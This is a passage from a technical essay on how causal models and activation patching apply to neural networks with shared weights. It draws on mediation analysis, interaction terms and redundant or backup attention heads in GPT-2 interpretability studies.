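Besserve, Sun and colleagues apply the principle to image-generating networks in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (2020). They split a network into two functions, V = f1(Z) and X = f2(V), and treat each as a mechanism with its own weights. In a generator of faces, they altered the last-layer filter that controls hair colour. The resulting faces had fluorescent hair, which is at best very rare in the training photographs, but the haircuts kept their shape because earlier layers control it.

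One toy model contains both modular and shared parts. Its first filter marks two positions in an image, and its second filter draws an eye at each. Stretching the first filter moves the eyes apart without changing their shape, as modularity requires. But the second filter draws both eyes, so no change to its weights can alter only one eye.

If the two uses of w count as two mechanisms, they violate both halves of the principle. Changing w from 2 to 3 turns A = 2·x1 into A = 3·x1 and B = 2·x2 into B = 3·x2, so a change to one mechanism influences the other. Each mechanism also gives information about the other. Anyone who sees x1 = 1 and A = 2 can infer that w = 2, and so knows the equation for B before seeing any value of B.

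Untying the weights in a copy of the network solves only half of the problem. The two weights can then change separately, but as long as they hold the copied values, each can still be inferred from the other. Networks whose weights were never tied can have a milder form of the same problem. Besserve and colleagues show that the next layer can often undo a change in the one before it, so many pairs of functions fit the data equally well. For example, if a two-layer network computes w2·w1·x and has learned to return 6x, then w2 must be 3 when w1 is 2. One can still overwrite w1 without changing w2, although the output will then be wrong. Informational dependence is thus common in trained networks, and ordinary gradient descent could make it worse in Besserve and colleagues' toy examples. Shared weights differ in that changing the mechanism at one use also changes it at the other.

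One could reply that there is only one mechanism. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) want networks to divide knowledge into somewhat independent pieces, each a function that the network can reuse on different objects. These two aims are compatible if a reused function counts once. Gravity, for example, does not violate the principle by following the same law on Mars and Venus. This seems the better way to count when a designer has tied the weights on purpose. It preserves the principle but complicates attribution, because the independent unit is then the function, and its separate uses are no longer independent mechanisms.

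### What carries over to neural networks

Cartwright contrasts her carburettor with a circuit diagram from a talk by Pearl, where one can change each of the circuit's inputs separately. One can also change a transformer's activations separately, but changing a shared weight alters several mechanisms at once, as changing a part of the carburettor can.

For activations, the toaster objection fails. Patching software in effect adds a term to each equation:

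A = w·x1 + u_A

B = w·x2 + u_B

In an ordinary run u_A and u_B are both zero, so the network on its own does not meet Cartwright's condition that no such term is always zero. It does meet the condition with patching, because a researcher can set u_A to 1 and leave u_B at 0, which moves A without moving B. Cartwright also asks why a term that is normally zero should have a probability distribution at all, let alone one that makes it independent of the other terms. Patching doesn't require a distribution, because the researcher chooses the value directly.

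This does not refute her more general claim that causation does not require modularity. She imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one cause in the chain without disturbing all the others. The steps inside would still cause one another. Similarly, customers who can reach a language model only over the internet cannot patch its activations, but those activations still cause its outputs. Modularity matters here because it lets a researcher with access to the model measure those effects one at a time.

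The toaster objection holds for the uses of a single weight. Overwriting the stored value of w changes the equations for A and B together, and the only way to separate them is to give one use its own copy of w, which is equivalent to unbolting the rack. It may seem arbitrary to accept patching but call copying a redesign, since both alter the program that runs. Indeed, if the 2 in A = 2·x1 is merely a constant, replacing the equation with A = 3·x1 is an ordinary intervention on A, and a patch can produce the same value for any given input. The replacement breaks the network's design only if the causal model includes w as a variable that both equations read, so whether two uses of a weight are modular depends on whether the model includes that weight.

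## Two causal models of a network with shared weights

The activation model of the running example contains only A, B and Y, with the number 2 written into the equations for A and B. The weight model also has a variable for w, so only this model can represent what the output would have been if training had ended with a different value of w. Both models describe the same program and give the same answer for every activation patch.

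### Adding variables for the weights

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) also uses the activation model. The model only defines what it means to intervene on the computation, and the paper notes that using it is not a claim that the network has discovered causes in the outside world.

Asiaee uses "hard intervention" to mean setting an activation to a constant, and "soft intervention" to mean replacing its equation with another function. Neither changes the stored weights.

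Overwriting activations and editing weights are different operations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists them separately, writing do(a = a') for activations and do(θ = θ') for weights. The second makes sense only in a causal model where θ is a variable.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, introduced mechanised structural causal models, which have such variables. They wanted a test for agents, defined roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their smallest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and chooses left or right. It ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's choice, its final position and its reward are ordinary variables. Each also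 has a mechanism variable, which holds, respectively, the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If an experimenter lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse changes its rule, so the graph has an arrow from the reward's mechanism variable to the choice's.

The exact definition divides the endogenous variables into equal numbers of ordinary variables and mechanism variables. Each ordinary variable V has exactly one mechanism parent, Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its ordinary parents. An intervention on V changes its value without changing Ṽ. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference with repeated trials. Intervening on the mechanism for the mouse's surroundings affects every trial, while intervening on an ordinary variable affects only one. Similarly, editing a neural network's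 weights affects every later prompt, while a patch affects a single run.

For the running example, the definition yields separate mechanism variables for A and B:

A = w_A·x1

B = w_B·x2

Y has a mechanism variable too, but its formula, A + B + A·B, never changes here. This model suits a network with two separate weights. If the network stores only one weight, the model must also represent that w_A and w_B are always equal.

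### One shared parent or two linked variables

The simplest option is a single variable w with arrows to both A and B. A and B still have exactly one mechanism parent each, but the model now has two mechanism variables for three ordinary ones, which departs from Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Game theory has a precedent in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), which models a driver who passes two motorway exits and cannot tell which one is ahead. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. The driver must follow the same decision rule at both exits, so the graph has one node for the rule, with an arrow to each decision. Fox and colleagues point out that earlier work had implicitly assumed that each mechanism variable has only one child.

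They also compare two kinds of poor memory in a player called Bob, who makes two moves in a coin game. Forgetful Bob doesn't remember what his first move was, but he can follow a different rule for each move. Absent-minded Bob doesn't know whether he has already moved, so one rule governs both moves. The graph of ordinary variables is the same in both cases, and only the mechanism variables distinguish them. A network with one shared weight and a network with two equal weights differ in the same way.

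In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues model an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. They start with a separate policy node for each of two rounds, then merge the two into one shared node. They treat an intervention on the merged node as setting both policies, just as setting w to 3 sets both of its uses to 3.

The alternative is to keep w_A and w_B and link them. The right link depends on what it means to intervene on one of them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows this for a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that run the same source code and therefore follow the same policy. If intervening on one policy means altering the compiled program on one machine, the other program is unaffected, and the source code is a common cause of both policies. If it means changing how the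 code compiles everywhere, the intervention also changes the opponent's policy, so there is an arrow from one policy to the other. A footnote mentions that there could also be arrows in both directions.

All three options are available for weights:

- **Common cause.** A variable t, the result of training, determines both w_A and w_B. Setting w_A to 3 leaves w_B at 2. This describes a program that stores the weight twice.
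- **One arrow.** The equation for w_B is w_B = w_A. Setting w_A to 3 changes both weights, but setting w_B to 3 leaves w_A at 2. This asymmetry is arbitrary if the network stores only one number.
- **Arrows both ways.** The equations are w_A = w_B and w_B = w_A. They treat the two uses alike, but any common value satisfies them. Kenton and colleagues allow cycles among mechanism variables, but they assume that the equations have a unique solution.

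An equality alone doesn't determine a causal direction. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) illustrates this with a room's temperature X1 and a thermometer's reading X2. The equation X1 − X2 = 0 is compatible with either one causing the other. To identify the temperature as the cause, the modeller must also specify that it is exogenous. For w_A − w_B = 0, there is no comparable reason to treat one use of the weight as the source of the other.

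Kenton and colleagues' modelling advice supports using the single variable w. They recommend logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. If a network stores only one weight, w_A = 3 rules out w_B = 2. The same problem affects their method for discovering arrows. It tests for an arrow from w_A to B by varying w_A while holding every other variable except B fixed, including w_B, which is impossible in a tied network.

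### Equality as a constraint

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, provide a way to keep both variables without drawing an arrow between them. Their main example is cholesterol. In its simplest form, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL:

LDL + HDL = TOT

Total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL, so they don't cause it in the way that cholesterol causes heart disease. But a standard causal model with all three as variables would let an experimenter set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, which is impossible because LDL and HDL alone add up to 190.

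A causal model with constraints has three components, (S, F, C). S lists the variables and their possible values, F contains the equations, and C is the set of complete assignments of values that satisfy the constraints. To find the result of an intervention, one replaces equations as usual and keeps only the solutions in C. Some variables need no equation, such as the total, which the constraint determines.

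Suppose a patient's diet fixes LDL at 120 and HDL at 70, for a total of 190. Setting LDL to 100 lowers the total to 170. However, if we set the total to 170, the equations have no solution, because LDL and HDL still add up to 190. Every statement about the result is then vacuously true, including contradictory ones.

Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation, disc(X), that disconnects a variable from its equation so that only the constraints limit its value. Setting the total to 170 while disconnecting LDL gives LDL = 100 and leaves HDL at 70. Disconnecting HDL instead gives HDL = 50. Disconnecting both allows any pair that adds up to 170, which makes the intervention ambiguous.

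The same method works for two equal weights. Let the equations be w_A = t and w_B = t, where training has produced t = 2, and let the constraint be w_A = w_B. The inputs are again 1 and 3.

- Setting w_A to 3 has no solution, because the equation for w_B still returns 2.
- Setting w_A to 3 while disconnecting w_B gives w_B = 3. Then A = 3, B = 9 and Y = 3 + 9 + 27 = 39.
- Setting w_A to 3 and w_B to 2 has no solution. It is as impossible as moving the rack of Cartwright's toaster without the lever.
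- Setting A to 3 still gives Y = 27, because the constraint applies only to the weights.

Disconnection leaves no ambiguity here. A cholesterol total is compatible with many pairs of parts, but the value of w_A fixes that of w_B.

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) takes a related approach with causal constraints models, in which every relation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For instance, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price, while the ideal gas law holds under all interventions. Structural equations would need two copies of the gas law, one for pressure and one for temperature, and setting both variables at once would override both copies and allow a state that violates the law. The two-way arrows between w_A and w_B have the same problem, because setting one weight to 3 and the other to 2 overrides both equations.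 In a causal constraints model, w_A − w_B = 0 can hold under every intervention, so setting the weights to different values has no solution.

This framework has no disconnection operation, as Beckers and colleagues note, but the lists can serve the same purpose for weights. If the modeller specifies that w_A = t and w_B = t hold only while nobody sets either weight, then setting w_A to 3 suspends both equations, and the constraint w_A = w_B makes w_B equal to 3. The lists also help the modeller avoid mistakenly treating B = 3A as a constraint. With inputs of 1 and 3, B = 3A holds whatever the value of w, but only as a consequence of the equations for A and B, so it no longer has to hold once someone sets either variable. If it held under all interventions, setting A to 3 would have no solution, because the equation for B would return 6 and the constraint would require 9.

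The following table gives the value of Y under each model, which is 20 without an intervention.

| Model | Set w_A to 3 | Set w_A to 3 and w_B to 2 | Set A to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation model | Not expressible | Not expressible | 27 |
| One shared parent w | 39 (by setting w) | Not expressible | 27 |
| Common cause of w_A and w_B | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Arrow from w_A to w_B | 39 | 27 | 27 |
| Equality constraint | 39 (with w_B disconnected) | No solution | 27 |

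The models disagree about changes to the weights but agree about the patch to A.

### The untied copy

This agreement about patches holds for every network. Proving this requires a precise definition of an untied copy. *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) describes weight sharing as a function ω that copies a short list of free coefficients v into every place where the network uses them. For a small convolution, y_j = ρ(a·x_j + b·x_{j+1}), the short list is v = (a, b). With three outputs, the network uses these two coefficients six times in total, so the full list is ω(v) = (a, b, a, b, a, b). In the running example, ω(w) = (w, w). The untied copy starts from the same full list but stores each entry as a separate number, so one can change an entry without changing the others.

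The claim is that a network and its untied copy give the same result for every input and every activation intervention. List the activations in the order in which the network computes them, V_1 to V_n, ending with the output. Each has an equation

V_i = f_i(input, V_1, ..., V_{i−1}; θ_i)

where θ_i is the part of ω(v) that V_i uses. The untied copy has the same functions f_i and the same numbers θ_i. With the numbers filled in, each equation reduces to V_i = g_i(input, V_1, ..., V_{i−1}), and g_i is the same function in both networks. The rest of the proof goes through the list in order:

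1. An activation intervention replaces the equations of some chosen activations with constants or with other functions of the input and earlier activations. Make the same replacements in both networks.
2. V_1 has the same value in both, because both compute it either with g_1 or with the same replacement.
3. If V_1 to V_{i−1} have the same values in both networks, then so does V_i, for the same reason.
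4. By induction, all the activations are equal, including the output.

The two networks also give identical outputs when a patch copies values from another prompt, because the run on that prompt is identical in both. A patching score, such as the recovery score that Asiaee uses, depends only on the outputs of such runs, so it is identical too. The proof also covers looped networks once they are unrolled. For example, let h1 = w·x and h2 = w·h1, with w = 2 and x = 1. Patching h1 to 5 gives h2 = 10, whether or not the second loop has its own copy of w.

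Tying weights therefore cannot bias a patching score. If a score for A is misleading, the cause must also be present in the untied copy. One candidate is the product A·B, which makes the effect of A depend on B.

It also follows that no patching experiment can detect tying. *Do Finetti* (2024) studies data in which all the observations share unknown mechanism parameters, and shows that identical interventions at different positions lead to the same distribution of results. In the running example, setting x1 to 3 gives A = 6, and setting x2 to 3 gives B = 6. This is evidence that the two uses have equal weights, but the untied copy gives the same results. Finding out whether the network stores one number or two requires reading its code or editing a weight.

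The proof applies only to activations, so experimenters need to be clear about what they overwrite. In a model with tied embeddings, replacing the embedding vector for "Rome" at one position is an activation patch. Overwriting the row for "Rome" in the embedding table is a weight edit, which affects every position where the word occurs and changes how the model scores "Rome" as a possible next word.

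### States that no shared weight can produce

With the inputs at 1 and 3, B = 3A for any shared weight w. If a researcher patches A to zero, B stays at 6 and the output falls from 20 to 6. No shared weight could produce this state, since A = 0 requires w = 0 and B = 6 requires w = 2. If w were zero, A, B and the output would all be zero. The patch therefore doesn't show what would happen if the weight were different.

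The patch shows what would happen if only the first use had a different weight. In the untied copy, w_A = 0 and w_B = 2 give A = 0, B = 6 and Y = 6. Kenton and colleagues mention in a footnote that an intervention on an ordinary variable can be thought of as a change to its mechanism that affects only that variable. This holds only if some setting of the mechanism produces the required value, which is not always the case: if x1 = 0, no weight makes A equal to 1, but a patch can. When A and B share the parent w, the change travels along the arrow from w to A but not along the arrow from w to B.

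The driver's decision rule has a similar limit. Under a deterministic rule, the driver either takes the first exit and gets 0 or never exits and gets 1. A passenger who grabs the wheel at the second junction can get the 4. That is the correct value of turning there, but no deterministic rule would obtain it.

With matrices, such states are less common than this example suggests. Suppose a shared matrix W turns the vectors x_1 to x_T at T positions into outputs y_1 to y_T. If the input vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any choice of outputs, some W produces them. If instead x_3 = x_1 + x_2, every W gives y_3 = y_1 + y_2, and patching y_3 alone breaks this relation. In the simplest case, two positions have the same input vector, so every W gives them the same output, and changing only one of the outputs creates a state that no W could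 produce.

Even where a suitable W exists, a patch does not predict the effect of installing W, because the new matrix would also change the network's computation on other prompts and wherever else the matrix is used on the same prompt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that patching and weight ablation depend on different quantities. If several components are redundant, patching one can flip a decision that ablating any one of them would not change. For similar reasons, *Weight Patching* (2026) treats activation patches as evidence about how information flows, and attributes a capability to a module's parameters only after intervening on those parameters.

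### Whether impossible states invalidate patching

A patch can be meaningful even if it puts the network in a state that no value of w could produce. With both weights at 2 and inputs of 1 and 3, the untied copy always produces A = 2 and B = 6, so it doesn't produce A = 0 and B = 6 without a patch either. Any patch that changes an activation creates a state that the network would not have reached by itself on that input. If this were enough to invalidate patching, it would also do so in networks without shared weights.

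The untied copy would reach the state if its weights were 0 and 2, whereas the tied network could not reach it with any weight. A defender of the objection could point to this difference, which matters for predicting the effect of editing or retraining the network. But the weights are fixed when the trained network processes a prompt, so the difference is irrelevant to explaining how it does that.

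A more serious concern is that patching can put the network in states it never reaches on any realistic input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching individual coordinates will often do this. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one run lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same problem can arise with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from their natural distribution. Their proof does not depend on whether the network shares weights.

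In the running example, the shape formed by the pairs (A, B) depends on how the inputs vary. If x1 and x2 each vary independently between 0 and 4 and w = 2, the pairs fill a square with sides from 0 to 8. The state A = 0 and B = 6 then occurs naturally when the inputs are 0 and 3. If x2 is always three times x1, the pairs lie on the line B = 3A, and patching A alone moves the network off that line. Both results also hold for the untied copy.

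Leaving the natural range is harmless if later computations ignore the difference, but Grant and colleagues warn that it can also activate pathways that are normally dormant. Suppose the output had an extra term:

Y = A + B + A·B + max(0, B − 4A)

On positive inputs with x2 = 3·x1, B is always less than 4A, so the extra term is zero and Y is still 20 for inputs of 1 and 3. Patching A to zero makes the term equal to 6, so Y falls to 12 instead of 6. This correctly measures what happens when A is zero and B is 6, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much A contributes on ordinary inputs, where the extra term is zero. Grant and colleagues hold that the harm depends on what a researcher concludes from the patch. Untying the weights would not help, because the untied copy has the same extra term and also returns 12.

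## What activation patching measures when components share a weight

A network and its untied copy give the same score for every activation patch, so any difficulty in interpreting these scores must come from the quantity that patching measures. This quantity is from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that divides a treatment's effect among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied mediation analysis to language models, with a change of prompt as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the mediator, the variable through which part of the effect passes.

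In one example, Vig and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the sentence "The nurse said that". The probability of "he" was 0.14 times that of "she", but replacing "nurse" with "man" raised this ratio to 13.1. They measured how much of such a change passes through each component, which is called the indirect effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses the same measure for the causal influence of any node in a network.

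### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013, first presented in 2001) explains these quantities in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin.

For a network, let a be the clean input, a' the corrupted input and M the mediator. Y(a) is the output on the clean input. Y(a, M(a')) is the output when the network runs on the clean input but M has its value from the corrupted run. Four effects follow:

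Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a')

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

Both indirect effects switch only M. The natural indirect effect switches it while the rest of the network processes the clean input, and the pure indirect effect switches it while the rest processes the corrupted input. The natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, because the Y(a, M(a')) terms cancel. The names vary between authors, and those used here follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). Pearl calls the pure indirect effect the "natural indirect effect".

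In the running example, let the clean inputs be 1 and 3 and the corrupted inputs 0 and 0, with A as the mediator. The clean output is 20 and the corrupted output is 0. With A = 0 and B = 6, the output is 6, and with A = 2 and B = 0, it is 2. The total effect is therefore 20, the natural direct effect is 6, the natural indirect effect is 14, and the pure indirect effect is 2.

Noising A, which copies its corrupted value into the clean run, lowers the output by 14. Denoising it raises the output of the corrupted run by 2, a recovery score of 10 percent. Both numbers exactly measure the effect that passes through A.

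### Why human studies need more assumptions

Researchers cannot compute a natural effect for a single patient. As Pearl explains, they would have to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated. The only way to find out is to treat the patient, who can then no longer serve as an untreated one. Studies therefore compare different people, which requires assumptions.

Some of these concern common causes. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, which uses aerobic exercise and Parkinson disease as its example, lists them. There must be no unmeasured common cause of exposure and outcome, mediator and outcome, or exposure and mediator. There must also be no common cause of mediator and outcome that the exposure affects.

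A further assumption links two situations that never occur together. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, state it as follows:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a'), for every value m

Here Y(a, m) is the outcome a person would have under treatment a with the mediator set to m, and M(a') is the mediator value the same person would have under the other treatment, a'.

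Their example is knee replacement, which improves quality of life partly by improving walking speed. They imagine a genetic marker that slows walking on a natural knee but not on an artificial one. The marker also causes scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. In patients without surgery the marker affects only walking speed, and in those with surgery it affects only scarring, so the ordinary conditions about common causes hold in both groups. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also those who would scar after it, so the cross-world assumption fails.

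Andrews and Didelez report that checking the assumption would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects". In such a trial, researchers would observe a person under one treatment, return everything to its earlier state and then observe the same person under the other. This is rarely possible in medicine. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) drops the assumption and gives only a range of possible values.

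Noising a network amounts to such a trial, because the corrupted run leaves the network unchanged for the clean run that follows. Vig and colleagues point out that networks therefore avoid the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe one unit under two treatments at once. The researcher can compute Y(a, M(a')) directly, without either kind of assumption.

This holds even in the hardest case for human studies, where the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez show that such a variable generally prevents researchers from identifying natural effects, even if they have measured it. In a transformer, the vector that enters a layer is such a variable, since an attention head takes it as input and the residual stream also carries it past the head, but researchers can still compute the natural effects by rerunning the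 network.

The same assumptions are needed when researchers estimate effects from recorded activations instead of rerunning the network. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) did this in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* to adjust for the topic of the conversation. They worried that political prompts attract toxic replies, so a component that only responds to politics might appear responsible for toxicity. After they reweighted their sample to balance topics, responsibility for toxic output was spread over more of the feed-forward blocks in two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini.

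Fotouhi and colleagues' method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that any prompt could occur with any combination of topic and activations. A deterministic network may break the second assumption, because the prompt fixes the activations. They reduced this problem by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions. They also argue that ordinary patching fails to remove the influence of topic. Topic cannot bias the effect of a patch for a given pair of prompts, but the topics in the sample determine which effects are averaged.

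### Two correct answers for one component

Exact numbers can still be hard to interpret. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein, and neither the drug nor the activated protein affects the disease without the other. The direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, yet the treatment works. By the other definition, the natural indirect effect through the protein is the entire benefit, because blocking the protein in a treated patient removes all of it.

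The product A·B is the same kind of joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues isolate it in a separate term:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

They prove that denoising one component gives PIE alone, while noising it gives NIE = PIE + INT. The total effect is PIE + NDE + INT. For A, INT is 20 − 2 − 6 + 0 = 12, which is the difference between the noising result of 14 and the denoising result of 2.

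Epidemiologists call this term mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula, as part of Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition. The fourth term, a second interaction, is zero if the mediator's reference value is its value on the corrupted input, so three terms are enough here.

A component can interact only with other parts of the network that carry the change in input around it. In the running example, B does this for A. In a transformer, the residual stream always provides such a path around every component. Patching a head changes one term in the stream's running sum but not the terms from earlier layers or from other heads in the same layer. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so the effect of changing one term can depend on the others.

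Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The first two factors are how far changing the input moves the component's output and its bypass. The last factor is the largest curvature of Ψ, the function from the residual stream to the output score, over the region between the four runs. If Ψ is linear there, the interaction is zero.

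The running example reaches this limit if we treat the pair (A, B) as its residual stream. Changing the input moves A by 2 and B by 6. The second-derivative matrix of A + B + A·B has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its norm is 1 and the limit is 2 × 6 × 1 = 12.

### How large the interaction is in trained models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by NIE and by PIE and measured the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

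Agreement was lower on indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it replaced all of them with random names. With random names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on a task about comparing years it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These results fit the limit on INT, because prompts that differ more move both the component and its bypass further.

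Measurements of individual heads explain the disagreement. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs with random replacement names, using the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong name.

One head that copies the correct name to the output has the highest PIE, 2.58. Its INT is −2.28, so its NIE is only 0.29 and it ranks twelfth by NIE. This head matters less on the clean prompt because other heads there already support the right answer. Another head, which helps detect the repeated name, has a PIE of 0.02 and an NIE of 1.08. Restoring it alone has almost no effect because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for the later heads to use.

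Ranking by either score alone would therefore misplace heads that the task depends on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as information about how components work together. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), whose *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* uses three hypothetical cases to give the interaction a medical meaning.

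Tests on artificial networks can miss the problem. Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting networks to check whether their methods recover a known mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair, because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method can therefore succeed on most of these programs without being tested on any appreciable interaction.

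### Patching several components together

Researchers usually go on to patch groups of components, and then further interactions appear. For two components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as the cost of patching both minus the two separate costs:

xINT(A, B) = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B)

For a larger group, the joint effect is the sum of its members' individual NIE scores plus one such interaction term for every subset of two or more members.

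In the running example, setting A to 0 lowers the output by 14. Setting B to 0 lowers it by 18, to 2. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 20, so the cross-interaction is 20 − 14 − 18 = −12. The product A·B contributes 12 to the clean output and disappears if either factor is zero. Each individual score therefore includes the full 12, and adding the two scores counts it twice.

Denoising errs in the opposite direction. Restoring A alone gains 2 and restoring B alone gains 6, but restoring both gains 20. The single scores leave out the product. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar gap when they restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of restoring several neighbouring layers together was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum of the effects of restoring each one, and 75 percent larger in one setting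 with five layers.

None of this comes from the shared weight, as a comparison of four small networks shows. The inputs are 1 and 3 throughout.

| Network | Cost of A = 0 | Cost of B = 0 | Cost of both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight 2, Y = A + B + A·B | 14 | 18 | 20 | −12 |
| Untied copy, Y = A + B + A·B | 14 | 18 | 20 | −12 |
| Separate weights 2 and 1, Y = A + B + A·B | 8 | 9 | 11 | −6 |
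| Shared weight 2, Y = A + B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The cross-interaction depends on how Y combines A and B. It is −A·B wherever the output contains their product, and it is zero in the last network even though that network shares its weight.

Large interactions also occur between heads that have separate weight matrices. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with values from the corrupted prompts, the logit difference fell by an average of 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by an average of only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the 26 heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

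The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this odd result. Replacing them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Replacing them once the circuit is gone raises it by 1.08, so without the circuit they favour the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. No single number describes what those 118 heads contribute, because even the sign of their contribution depends on whether the circuit is intact.

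### Redundant causes

A positive cross-interaction means that removing two components together does more damage than the separate removals combined, usually because each can do the other's job. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, described this problem two years earlier with a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing them one at a time would identify neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

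A network can reproduce the example if its output is the larger of two activations, Y = max(A, B). With w = 2 and an input of 1 at both positions, A, B and Y all equal 2. Setting either activation to 0 leaves Y unchanged, but setting both to 0 lowers Y by 2, so the cross-interaction is +2. Denoising does find both causes, because restoring either activation in the corrupted run returns Y to 2. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions.

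Weight sharing might make such duplicates more common, since applying one matrix to the same vector at two positions gives the same result. But the untied copy contains the same duplicates, so untying would not make them easier to find.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that overlapping effects are often additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since measured partial redundancy in GPT-2 small. On the task about years, ablating the feed-forward block of layer 1 reduces performance by 0.37 and ablating that of layer 2 reduces it by 0.52, but ablating both reduces it by 1.11, which is more than the sum of the separate effects.

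Backup components are better documented. They do little until another component fails, and philosophers call this preemption. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small. The correct name's lead, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

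Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same scores as an irrelevant component on every measure that tests one component at a time in the intact model. They instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads. The difference equals the sum of all interactions between that head and the removed group. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew placed a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

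Which heads count as backups may depend on how researchers disable the main heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. They disabled the main heads by inserting activations from another prompt. Gong and colleagues describe ablation as zeroing a component's contribution, so the two results are not directly comparable.

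### Chains of causes

One event can also cause a second, and the second cause a third, without the third depending on the first. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

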